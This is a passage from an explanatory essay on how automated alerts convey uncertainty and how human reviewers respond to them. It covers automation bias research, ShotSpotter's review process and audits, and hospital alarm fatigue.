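N. H. Ravindranath, who had helped the panel draft a summary for policymakers, was not persuaded. He told Verma, Howgego and Padma that delegates from 195 countries had understood the terms and that none had seriously objected. But people who misread a word in different ways have no reason to object to it, and Kent's board had not objected to "serious possibility" either.

Ho and colleagues tried to bring the definitions closer to ordinary usage. They set each phrase's range from American respondents' answers, then tested the new ranges on British and Australian readers. Between 40 and 50% of those readers' interpretations fell within the new ranges, compared with about 26% for the official ones. An organisation that wants its dispatchers to use three or four set phrases could, with little effort, ask them what each phrase means to them before fixing the definitions, though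 it should still print the number alongside the phrase.

### Whether admitting doubt costs trust

Organisations may leave out doubt because they fear that people will stop believing them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments, with 4,249 people, that tested this fear. In the first experiment, participants read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only the central figure. Others also saw a range, such as "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000", or a sentence saying that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

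Across the four experiments, a range lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 standard deviations, a small effect, while the vague sentence lowered it by 0.55. The range had no measurable effect on trust in the people behind the figure. The team then tested 1,531 readers on the live BBC News website. When an article gave unemployment as 3.9% "(between 3.7% and 4.1%)", readers noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and the statisticians just as much. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found much the same with Covid-19 statistics and 10,519 people. Earlier results were more mixed. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes some studies in which 8 to 20% of participants took a range as a sign of dishonesty or incompetence, although more took it as a sign of honesty and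 competence.

One finding was that readers thought a figure no more uncertain when the only sign of doubt was the word "estimated" than when it had no qualifier. In an alert, a lone "possible" in front of "gun" may be just as easy to overlook.

These readers were judging statistics, not making decisions, so the results can't show how a nurse would respond to an uncertain alert. They are evidence against the claim that admitting uncertainty about numbers ruins a source's reputation. And recipients should trust an alert marked with a 9% chance of being true less than one that reads only "gun detected".

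### Showing users how sure the AI is

Calibrating a model's probabilities does not necessarily improve the decisions people make with them. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, showed 150 online workers 20 rain forecasts each and asked how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. Different groups saw probabilities from an uncalibrated model, a calibrated one, or versions the researchers had adjusted for how people perceive probabilities. A second experiment used loan applications. Calibration alone did not bring people's decisions into line with the forecasts, but calibration plus the adjustment did. Participants reported about the same trust in the model whichever version they saw.

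The adjustment comes from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people weigh risks. It holds that people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller:

w(p) = p^γ ÷ (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Here p is the stated probability, w(p) is the weight people give it, and γ sets the strength of the distortion. With the researchers' value of 0.71, a stated 90% feels like about 79%, and a stated 5% feels like about 11%. Their system therefore displays an exaggerated number so that the reader gets the right impression. This may work for one person looking at one screen, but it is risky in an alert chain, because the next person may copy the exaggerated number into a log or combine it with other evidence as if it were the real probability.

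In other experiments, statements of confidence changed how much people relied on an AI but did not help them tell when it was wrong. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a study by Zhang and colleagues in which people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, but their decisions did not improve. The cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for the people, so their own judgment was no better than its recommendations. The paper also describes evidence that hedged wording made people accept fewer answers, both right and wrong.

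Telling people the system's overall accuracy may not help much either. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. Their own accuracy rose when they saw its answer, but only to 49.8%. If the AI was as accurate on these questions as on earlier ones, they would have done far better by copying it every time. Adding explanations made them more confident but no more accurate. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explaining the AI's uncertainty changed neither people's confidence in their decisions nor how much they said they relied on the AI. They were slightly more confident when the AI's certainty was high, with or without an explanation.

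Other results are better. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and AI systems answering questions together, found that explanations pointing to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching between answers by 12%. The paper also cites medical research in which doctors diagnosed more accurately when they saw the AI's confidence. The results may depend on what the person can do with the information. A low confidence score is much more useful to someone who can open another camera feed or walk over to the patient than to a reviewer who has only the same blurred frame as the software.

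### Caveats that vary with the case

A caveat gives the reader information about an alert only if some alerts don't carry it. Suppose a face-matching camera sends 100 alerts, of which nine are correct, and every one carries the line "This result may be wrong". A reader who sees the line should still give the match a 9% chance of being correct, because the line appears on true and false alerts alike.

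Now suppose the system adds the caveat "image blurred, face turned away" only when it is true, and that it is true of one of the nine correct alerts and 50 of the 91 false ones. An alert with the caveat has a one in 51 chance of being correct, or 2%. An alert without it has an eight in 49 chance, or 16%, which is about eight times as high. When the caveat appears, the reader also knows to look for a sharper picture taken from the front.

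This works only if mistakes are more common when the condition is present, which the organisation can check against its log. It also stops working if the caveat appears too often. If 98 alerts in 100 come from blurred images, "image blurred" has become another standing caveat. Directive 203 tells analysts to avoid boilerplate when they explain whether a judgement has changed, and that advice applies here too.

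Standing caveats are useful for setting rules about what a recipient may do. For example, "investigative lead only" on a face match sets the same rule for every match. People can also attach such a caveat so firmly that it's hard to lose. Kent described tables of highly speculative figures that the agencies overprinted in red with an instruction never to use them without the full cautionary text. But an alert may also need information about the particular case, which a standing caveat doesn't provide.

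### When there is no time for probabilities

Practitioners object that this is too slow. A writer in The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, calls the directive's scale restrictive and cumbersome. The writer argues that analysts often do their best work in a quick email or phone call, and that a customer who hears "likely" seldom gains from a debate over whether it should be "very likely". A police officer driving to a school has even less time than an analyst's customer.

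The objection is right about fine distinctions. If a dispatcher can only send a patrol car, send an armed team or wait, the dispatcher needs only three grades of probability, not seven, provided that each leads to a different response. The objection is also right that nobody should have to work out a positive predictive value on the road. But the organisation can do that arithmetic months earlier and put the result in the message as a phrase that takes two seconds to say, such as "about one in ten of these is real".

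An officer who hears "gun detected", with no mention of doubt, still has to judge how likely a gun is, and the wording pushes that judgment close to certainty. None of the experiments above involved responders with only seconds to decide, so the best wording for radio is still a guess. An organisation could compare wordings by running drills with two versions of the same message.

An officer under pressure may find a short description of the evidence, such as "one blurred picture, nobody has seen it in person", more useful than any number, because it shows what to check on arrival.

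### One alert, written twice

Here is an invented alert of the kind that the district's software might send to a school's security manager before anyone has reviewed it:

> RED ALERT: GUN DETECTED. East corridor. Match 71%. AI-generated. Verify before acting.

And here is a better version:

> MAY BE A GUN: east corridor, camera 14, 10:42 (alert 212). The alert is based on one blurred frame of an object half hidden by a sleeve. Nobody has checked the picture. Of the last 100 alerts sent before review, 9 showed a gun. An operator is checking camera 15. Everyone on this list will get an update by 10:44.

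The revised alert reads "may be a gun" instead of "gun detected" because the software detected only a pattern that resembles a gun. The doubt comes first and is part of the claim, so a manager who reads out only the opening words will still pass it on. The revised alert omits the red label because every earlier alert had one.

The count replaces "Match 71%", which most readers would take as a 71% chance of a gun. It covers all unreviewed alerts, clear and blurred, so a reader can reasonably put the chance for this blurred one somewhat below 9%. If the district had enough records to count blurred alerts separately, it could print that figure, but it would need to label it so that readers didn't discount for the blur twice. The figure must also change as the alert moves on. Once a reviewer with the error rates assumed earlier has passed the alert, the chance of a gun is about 47%, and a message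 that still gave 9 in 100 would badly understate the danger.

"Verify before acting" was an order that didn't specify what to verify or who should do it. The new version describes the weakness in this picture and names the check already under way. The line "Nobody has checked the picture" keeps the manager from assuming that a person has confirmed the alert, and the operator can delete it once someone has checked.

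Someone who hears about the gun from two people can tell from the camera, time and alert number that both are repeating the same alert. Recipients have been promised an update, so they have reason to expect a correction, and the operator has a list of the people who must get it.

The new message is about four times as long, which is fine on a screen but too long for a radio. The district could decide in advance on a short version for radio use: "May be a gun, east corridor, one blurred picture, nobody has checked it." This leaves out the count and the alert number but keeps the doubt and the reason for it.

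## Having a person check the alert

The better version of the school alert included the line "Nobody has checked the picture", which an operator could delete after reviewing the picture. Vendors and their customers often point to this kind of review when someone doubts the software. But it adds little if the reviewer tends to make the same mistakes as the machine, as the invented school district showed.

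Automation bias makes such shared mistakes more likely and leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a real event because the machine did not flag it. A guard who stops watching the monitors because the software is on will make errors of this kind. In a commission error, a person accepts a false alert despite available evidence against it, as when a guard confirms the umbrella alert without looking at the next frame.

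Most alert reviewers see only what the software has flagged, so they can't catch the guns it misses. They can make the alerts more trustworthy by rejecting false ones, but they add misses of their own whenever they reject a true one.

### The flight simulator experiments

In the classic test of automation bias, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), 80 students flew a simple flight simulator. Half had only the gauges, and the other half also had a computer that monitored the gauges and recommended what to do. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. The gauges were always right, so anyone who looked at them could catch the computer's mistakes.

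Students who relied on the computer missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. When the computer gave bad advice that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) treated the results as a warning about the design of modern cockpits.

The experiments concentrated on the computer's failures, so the results look more damning than they are. Skitka's NASA report *Automation* adds that people with the aid did modestly better on the events it handled correctly. Suppose that an aid raises the share of events people catch from 97% to 99% when it flags the event, and lowers it to 59% when it misses the event. People then catch more events with the aid than without it only if it flags more than 95% of them.

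*Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found both kinds of error even among experienced professional pilots. Some pilots who shut down a healthy engine after a false fire warning later remembered other signs of fire that the simulator had never shown. A person reviewing an alert could likewise misremember supporting evidence and honestly write "confirmed on second camera" in the log.

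### Attention, workload and shared responsibility

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that attention was central. People have limited attention, and when they have several things to do at once, they shift it away from the task that a machine seems to be handling well. This is often sensible, since checking a reliable machine usually turns up nothing, but it means the person is looking elsewhere when the machine fails.

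People also save effort by using the machine's answer as a shortcut, especially if they believe it can analyse the evidence better than they can. Even those who look at the raw evidence may not take it in. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which mammogram readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested that there was no cancer. They fixed their eyes on the cancers less often and for less time.

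The third cause is shared responsibility. People tend to work less hard in a group than alone, and they may treat a machine as another member of the group. A reviewer may pass a doubtful clip because an officer will look at the scene anyway, while the officer assumes the reviewer has already ruled out an umbrella.

Parasuraman and Manzey found the bias in beginners and experts, and in individuals and teams. They also concluded that training and instructions did not prevent it. Later studies of training have given mixed results.

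### Experts with wrong advice, and with good advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI had produced, and the researchers had made 12 of those ratings wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the AI rating was right | Correct when it was wrong |
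|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misjudged more than half of the cases the AI had rated wrongly. The table compares good advice with bad, so it can't show whether the radiologists would have done better without AI. Because the researchers chose the AI's mistakes themselves, the finding largely holds even though today's programs make fewer mistakes than those of 2023.

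A small randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues in 2025 found a similar effect in doctors who had taken 20 hours of training in the use of AI. The 44 doctors diagnosed written cases with advice from a language model. Those who received only sound advice scored about 85%, and those whose advice contained planted errors in half of their cases scored about 73%. The errors lowered scores despite the training, but the trial had no untrained group to show whether the training had helped.

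Other results favour using AI. In a 2025 study by Eisemann and colleagues of 463,094 women screened for breast cancer at 12 German sites, radiologists with AI support found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.7 without it, and called back slightly fewer women for further tests. The radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the study was not a randomised trial, but it measured the results of real screening, including the effects of the AI's ordinary mistakes. Experiments with planted errors show how people respond to a wrong answer, but to estimate an AI's overall effect, researchers also need to know how often it is wrong.

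### When people reject good advice

People also ignore machines that are right. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley) calls this disuse, and calls overreliance misuse. In the quiz experiment described earlier, people who knew that an AI was usually right still scored far below it. Goh and colleagues found something similar in a 2024 trial that gave 50 doctors difficult cases. Doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points more than the doctors without it. The researchers wrote the prompts for that comparison, which may have raised its score, but the doctors clearly could have gained much more from using it.

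A reviewer who dismisses a true alert does as much harm as one who accepts a false one, and the harm may be harder to notice. Nobody goes to the scene after a dismissal, so nobody finds out that the alert was true.

Whether people trust an AI's advice too little or too much depends partly on how much they know about AI. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, had 9,000 adults in nine countries decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile, with advice from an AI or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little more experience relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those with the most. This suggests that a one-hour introduction to the software could move an organisation's reviewers from slight distrust to over-reliance.

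More thorough training may do better. A follow-up experiment in May 2025 compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the results suggested training against automation bias could work for military personnel, but said the cadets' training was probably not typical of the armed forces.

PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, a review for hospital safety staff, cites research finding that people question a system less once they think it is right at least 70% of the time. It also reports that people who are confident in their own judgement are less prone to over-reliance. That confidence would presumably also make them more likely to overrule a machine that is right. Frequent false alarms make people more likely to reject alerts, and some research finds that high stakes do too.

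Incentives probably matter as much as psychology. A reviewer whose employer pays a penalty for missed events, but none for false alerts, has good reason to approve doubtful alerts. New York City had a gunshot detection contract like this.

### ShotSpotter

ShotSpotter, made by a company now called SoundThinking, listens for gunfire in more than 170 towns and cities. Microphones on street lights and similar structures pick up loud, sudden noises. Software estimates where a noise came from by comparing when it reached each microphone, and classifies it as a gunshot or something else. An employee at a review centre then listens to the recording and can change the classification. If the employee decides it was a gunshot, the company alerts the police. The company aims to finish all this in under 60 seconds.

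The company added the reviewers in 2011, after years of leaving the job to police and emergency dispatchers. A company witness testified that the system sometimes gave false positives because "it doesn't have an ear to listen". According to the Associated Press, a confidential 19-page manual listed factors for reviewers to consider, including whether the noise had the rhythm of gunfire, whether its trace looked like "a sideways Christmas tree", and "100% certainty of gunfire in reviewer's mind". Compelling audio could outweigh everything else. Robert Maher, an expert on gunshot acoustics who read the manual, said that some recordings were obvious, but that a listener could talk himself into hearing a shot in others.

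In 2021 the company said that its reviewers disagreed with the software about 10% of the time. This shows that they were not approving everything automatically, but whether they improved the results depends on how often they were right when they disagreed. Geoffrey Morrison, a forensic scientist, told the Associated Press that the company should test whether the software and reviewer together do better than the software alone. Morrison had worked on a study of voice identification in which every human listener did worse than the software.

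In 2020 ShotSpotter's software classified a noise in Chicago as a firecracker with 98% confidence, and a reviewer quickly relabelled it a gunshot. Prosecutors used ShotSpotter data in charging Michael Williams with the murder of a man shot in his car. Williams spent nearly a year in jail before a judge dismissed the case for lack of evidence. The reviewer may have been right about the noise, since someone had shot the victim. But anyone who received only the final label could not have known that the software and the reviewer had disagreed.

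In New York, the alert police receive can also include the number of shots, whether there seemed to be several shooters and whether they seemed to have automatic weapons. These details make the report sound more certain, but they all depend on the noise having been gunfire. In Chicago, a police analyst passed the alert to the city's emergency centre, which sent officers with the same priority as for a gun crime in progress.

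#### What the police found

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department’s Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) examined 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021, all of which had passed the company's review. Police recorded evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 cases, or 9% of all alerts and 11% of those with a recorded outcome.

New York's results were similar. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight* (2024) found that police confirmed between 8% and 20% of alerts as shootings in the months it sampled. In June 2023, officers responded to 940 alerts. They confirmed 122 as shootings (13%) and judged 47 unfounded (5%), for example because the noise came from firecrackers. They could not tell whether the other 771 (82%) were shootings. Officers spent about 427 hours on the alerts they did not confirm.

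Critics often treat the unconfirmed alerts as false. In its reply to the audit, SoundThinking (2024) objected that a missing shell casing does not prove that nobody fired. Revolvers keep their casings, casings from shots fired in a car may stay inside it, and some shooters pick them up. Bullets often hit nobody, and witnesses may refuse to talk. The company also cited a police estimate that people fail to report 75 to 80% of shots, and supplied recordings of what it called obvious gunfire that police never confirmed.

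The objection is sound. On the June figures, anywhere from 13% to 95% of alerts could have been true. The low figure assumes that all the unsettled alerts were false, and the high figure that they were all true. Neither extreme is likely, but the police records can't narrow the range much.

The same argument undermines the company's claim of 97% accuracy. Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022*, which the company commissioned, confirmed a figure of 97.69%. However, the company's calculation starts with possible errors that its clients report. An officer who finds an empty street has no evidence of an error to report, so the alert presumably counts as correct. Max (2023), in *SoundThinking’s Black-Box Gunshot Detection Method*, argues that the company has never done the validation testing that would settle the matter. Max heads the forensic division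 of a public defender's office, which has an interest in challenging such evidence, but the criticism does not depend on that interest. Testers could fire guns and set off fireworks at known times, then count the mistakes made by the software, by the reviewers and by the two together.

New York's contract did not reward fewer false alerts. It set a target of 90% for this measure:

Performance = alerts sent ÷ (alerts sent + shootings the system missed + shootings it wrongly dismissed)

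False alerts raise the company's score because they increase the number of alerts sent. In February 2022 the company sent 105 alerts in Manhattan, missed 25 shootings and wrongly dismissed five, for a score of 78%. Another 165 alerts, all false, would have raised the score to the 90% target. There is no evidence that the company did this, and it fell short of the target in Manhattan in most months of 2022. But the New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* said that the contract gave the company a significant incentive to over-report.

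ShotSpotter does have benefits that a low confirmation rate doesn't reflect. In June 2023, officers in New York reached the scene an average of 98 seconds sooner after an alert than after an emergency call about shots outdoors. Nobody had called about 33 of the 122 confirmed shootings. The National Institute of Justice's *I Studied ShotSpotter in Chicago and Kansas City* also reports faster responses to alerts, and no more enforcement after them than after emergency calls.

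However, the Chicago inspectors also found officers using the general frequency of alerts in an area as a reason to stop or search someone. They read 72 police reports of stops that mentioned ShotSpotter but did not match a particular alert by number, and ten gave this reason. One officer patted down a man partly because of "many Shot Spotter alerts" nearby and found no weapon. Police had found no evidence of a gun crime after most of those alerts, but the total still gave the neighbourhood a reputation for gunfire. Repeated false alerts from a building site, for example, can make everyone who walks past it look more suspicious.

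Chicago later stopped using ShotSpotter. CBS News' *City making changes to Chicago's gunshot detection pilot program* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the city was revising a plan to test gunshot detection again.

### Designing a better check

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, studied accidents involving cars, airliners and air-defence systems and recommended a mix of training, design and process. An organisation has four main design choices for alert review.

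A reviewer who records a judgment before seeing the machine's answer can't use that answer as a shortcut. Fogliato and colleagues tested this order in 2022 with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional finding first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. This order therefore leads reviewers to accept less bad advice but also to reject some good advice.

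The German screening programme had a way to limit that problem. If a radiologist judged a scan normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, the software highlighted the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to look again. Radiologists found about 200 cancers this way. However, the software marked some scans as normal in advance, so radiologists saw its assessment of those scans before making their own.

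Alert reviewers also know that the software has flagged every clip in their queue, which makes it harder to judge each clip independently. The organisation can mix in clips that the software passed as harmless, without telling reviewers which are which. Reviewers then have to judge each clip by what it shows, and they may catch some of the software's misses. However, they also have more clips to review, which is a problem when an alert needs a response within seconds.

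**Using two reviewers.** A second reviewer helps only if the two work separately. Parasuraman and Manzey found that teams share the bias, which suggests that a second person at the same screen, or a supervisor who sees the first verdict, will add little. The organisation also has to decide what happens when the reviewers disagree. In the invented school district, requiring two independent reviewers to both pass an alert raises the share of true alerts to about 90%, but they then reject about one in ten of the real guns the software flagged. If either can pass an alert, they reject only one in 400, but just a third of the alerts sent on are true. A school might send someone to look if either reviewer passes the alert, and send an armed team only if both do.

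**Giving the reviewer time and new evidence.** A ShotSpotter reviewer works mainly from the same recording as the software and has less than a minute to judge it. Morrison warned that this time pressure makes mistakes more likely. A street camera or a call to someone nearby could provide evidence that isn't in the recording, and police in New York can already check cameras after an alert. None of the experiments above measured how much such checks help.

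Longer review also delays the response. Another 98 seconds would cancel ShotSpotter's average measured lead over emergency calls in New York, though the true lead is larger because callers take time to pick up the phone. An organisation can avoid some of the delay by sending the alert after a quick look, marked as such, while a second reviewer checks the cameras. Officers can start driving when they get the alert and decide how to approach once they hear from the second reviewer.

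Requiring a written reason for each decision is meant to make reviewers look harder before deciding. Mosier and colleagues told some of their pilots that they would have to account for their performance, and it made no significant difference. But pilots who felt accountable, whatever they had been told, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. In a later experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students who expected to justify their overall performance or their accuracy showed less automation bias. Neither study proves that a text box would help a reviewer with 40 clips in the queue, who might soon paste in the same sentence every time.

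If an organisation does require reasons, it should require them for agreement as well as disagreement. Otherwise, confirming alerts becomes the quickest way to clear the queue. The reason should also go out with the alert. With a note such as "Software rated this a firecracker, reviewer heard three evenly spaced shots", which takes a few seconds to type, Chicago's police and prosecutors would have known that the label was in dispute.

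## Keeping checkers attentive when most alerts are false

Reviewers will spend most of their time rejecting false alerts, however well an organisation designs its review. After a few weeks of false alerts caused by umbrellas, a reviewer expects another umbrella in the next clip, and may only glance at it or leave it in the queue. This is called alarm fatigue, and hospitals have the best evidence on it because their monitors have been interrupting nurses since the late 1960s.

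### A month of alarms in San Francisco

In March 2013, Drew, Harris and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five intensive care units with 77 beds in total. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014) reports 2,558,760 alarms in 31 days. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day. A nurse looking after two patients would hear one about every four minutes. If each took two minutes to check, checking them all would take about six hours of a 12-hour shift.

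Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms by hand. These were all the month's alarms of six types that warn of abnormal heart rhythms. The nurses compared each one with the heart tracing and any blood pressure and pulse readings, and found that 88.8% were false.

| Alarm | Number checked | False |
|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation (the heart quivers and pumps no blood) | 158 | 32% |
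| Asystole (no heartbeat) | 792 | 67% |
| Ventricular tachycardia (a fast, possibly fatal rhythm) | 3,861 | 87% |
| Pause (three seconds without a beat) | 2,239 | 88% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm (usually harmless) | 4,361 | 95% |
| Ventricular bradycardia (a very slow rhythm) | 1,260 | 97% |

One patient produced 5,725 of these alarms, or 45%. That patient's heartbeat gave a weak signal at most of the electrodes, and the software made poor use of the one that picked it up clearly. But this patient doesn't explain the overall result, because even if all 5,725 alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

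Even when an alarm was true, the patient seldom needed treatment. There were 168 true ventricular tachycardia alarms, excluding those from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode by itself. Only 12 of those 168 episodes lasted the 30 seconds at which guidelines recommend treatment. All 12 were life-threatening, and they occurred in six patients, five of whom died.

Hospital alarms have remained frequent since 2013. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (2025) counted 396,011 monitor alarms in two months across several emergency departments, but could not determine how many were true.

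### Deaths and overridden warnings

The Joint Commission's *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013) warned US hospitals that alarm failures were killing patients. The commission, which accredits hospitals, had received reports of 98 alarm-related events in three and a half years, 80 of them fatal. A Food and Drug Administration database held reports of 566 alarm-related deaths between January 2005 and June 2010. In 2010, a man with a head injury set off alarms as his heart rate climbed and his blood oxygen fell. Staff did not respond for an hour, until another alarm signalled that he had stopped breathing.

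Most of these reports are voluntary, so the true numbers are probably higher, and the Joint Commission cautions against using its figures to estimate how common such events are. The term "alarm-related" is also broad. In 30 of the 98 events the alarm system was missing or inadequate, and in 25 staff could not hear the alarm everywhere they needed to. The commission names alarm fatigue as the most common contributing factor, but we can't tell from its counts how many of the 80 patients would have lived if the monitors had sounded fewer alarms.

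Doctors ignore warnings on their screens too. When a doctor orders a drug, the ordering software may warn of an allergy or a dangerous combination, and the doctor can override the warning. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%.

Many of these overrides were good decisions, although the rates are often quoted as evidence of fatigue. Across the studies, experts who reviewed the records judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate, for example because the patient had already taken the drug without trouble. As *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) points out, an override may reflect a duplicate message or a known exception, so a hospital can't measure fatigue by counting overrides.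 It has to find out whether staff are also dismissing the alerts that matter.

### Matching responses to the share of true alarms

Laboratory experiments show more directly how false alarms change behaviour. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded roughly as often as the alarms were true. The rest answered nearly all of the alarms or nearly none.

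Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested a wider range of alarm reliability. In their first experiment, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant with alarms that were true between 10% and 90% of the time, and could not check whether an alarm was true. By the second round, students whose alarms were true 10% of the time answered 16% of them on average, while students whose alarms were true 70% or 90% of the time answered almost all of them.

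The averages hid large differences between people. Of the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than nine alarms in ten, 16 answered some, and three answered nearly all. A hospital or monitoring centre with an average response rate of 40% may therefore have some staff who still answer every alarm and others who have stopped answering.

Whether ignoring alarms is sensible depends on the costs. Let p be the chance that an alarm is true, M the cost of ignoring a true alarm and F the cost of answering a false one. Answering is worthwhile when the expected cost of ignoring the alarm is larger:

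p × M > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F ÷ (F + M)

In the chemical plant, students lost two points for either mistake, so the best strategy was to ignore every alarm when fewer than half were true and answer every alarm when more than half were. Matching does worse. If 70% of alarms are true and a student answers a random 70% of them, the student is right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), against 70% for answering them all. Ignoring alarms also had a benefit, because students whose alarms were mostly false got more of their other work done.

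The cut-off is much lower for rare, grave events. If missing a cardiac arrest is 1,000 times as bad as a wasted walk to the bedside, the cut-off is about 0.1%, so a nurse should answer every alarm that has a 10% chance of being true. A nurse who instead matches their response rate to that chance will answer only one alarm in ten and, unless something helps them pick out the true ones, will miss nine arrests in ten.

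But the formula applies to a single alarm, and a nurse with 187 alarms in a shift can't treat each as if it were the only one. Every walk to a false alarm takes time from another patient, so F rises with the number of alarms, and telling staff to take every alarm seriously doesn't change that.

### How a learned discount replaces the score

People who learn from experience how often alarms are true tend to learn one rate for all of them. In San Francisco, the monitors gave the same three-beep crisis signal for ventricular fibrillation, asystole and ventricular tachycardia. Based on counts published by Drew and colleagues, that signal was true 18% of the time overall, but 68% of the time for ventricular fibrillation and 13% for ventricular tachycardia. A nurse who reacted only to the beeps would badly underestimate how often ventricular fibrillation alarms were true and slightly overestimate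 how often ventricular tachycardia alarms were.

False alerts can also lead a reviewer to disregard a score. Suppose a reviewer has seen 99 false gun alerts, nearly all with scores just above the threshold, and the hundredth scores 0.98. The reviewer expects another umbrella because the first 99 were umbrellas. The system may have been right to rank this alert far above the others, but the reviewer has replaced its score with their own estimate.

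Someone outside the unit hasn't learned to discount the alerts. A police officer who receives only the hundredth alert doesn't know about the other 99 and may take "gun detected" at face value. The most experienced people would then give the alert too little weight, while the officer acting on it gives it too much. Reviewers seldom pass on their doubt, because it's a habit and isn't written in the message.

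The part of this argument about outsiders is an inference, because none of these experiments tested people who were meeting an alarm for the first time and had no record to judge it by. The nearest evidence on exposure comes from *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, a study of warnings about drugs that can harm the kidneys. Over three years, prescribers who received more than 20 of these warnings overrode 90.5% of them, and those who received fewer overrode 70% on average.

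That difference is consistent with prescribers learning to discount the warning, though those who received it often may have had different patients. The 70% also shows that prescribers who rarely saw this warning did not take it at face value. But they were not new to alerts, since the software had sent the average prescriber about 115 of all kinds.

The count of past outcomes in the rewritten school alert would let outsiders judge how much to discount such alerts, which they can't do now. With a separate count for each alert type or score band, reviewers could also see which alerts deserve more attention.

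### Cutting the number of alarms

Many alarms come from limits that don't suit the patient. One patient in the San Francisco study had a persistent irregular heartbeat averaging 130 to 135 beats per minute, and the monitor's upper limit was 130. The monitor produced 211 alarms an hour for six days. A nurse could have stopped most of them by raising the limit to 150 and silencing the repeated messages about the irregular rhythm.

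Hospitals can also change the default alarm limits for all patients. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (2026), a review, describes a US study by Clemenson and Tellson in which adjusting the heart-rate and breathing-rate limits by 15% cut alarms that needed no action by 43%, with no reported loss of safety. The changes can be small. The medical intensive care unit in *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates* had lowered its blood oxygen limit from 90% to 88% and lengthened the alarm delay from 10 to 15 seconds.

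Delays work because many readings cross a limit for only a moment. Drew and colleagues cite an analysis of stored data in which lengthening a delay from 5 to 15 seconds would have cut alarms by 70%, though the analysis had no data on patient outcomes. For patients monitored at home, *Alert burden when monitoring patients' vital signs continuously at home* (2026) reports that removing faulty readings and brief or mild deviations cut the median number of alerts per patient per day from 74 to five. That figure doesn't measure how many illnesses were caught or missed.

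The drawback of a delay is that staff respond later when the alarm is true. If the San Francisco monitors had waited 10 seconds before sounding for ventricular tachycardia, they would have dropped 85% of the true alarms, all for episodes that ended on their own within 10 seconds. Waiting 30 seconds would have dropped more, but every episode that lasted that long was a cardiac arrest, and Drew's team judged such a delay too extreme.

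Boston Medical Center combined several of these methods. Its pilot ward had 28 monitored patients and 87,870 audible alarms a week. According to America's Essential Hospitals' *Sorting Sounds* (2014), a task force sorted alarms by clinical importance, turned off the sound for unimportant ones and required staff to respond to all the important ones. Audible alarms fell by 89%, or from about 450 per patient per day to about 50. James Piepenbrink, the hospital's head of clinical engineering, told PatientCareLink in *Boston Medical Center Tackles Alarm Fatigue and Noise* that staff also responded more, because the remaining alarms all required action.

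The hospital had no incident reports involving cardiac alarms afterwards. This is weak evidence of safety, because people can report only the missed events they notice, and *Sorting Sounds* gives no earlier count for comparison. The project did not systematically look for events that the silenced alarms would have caught.

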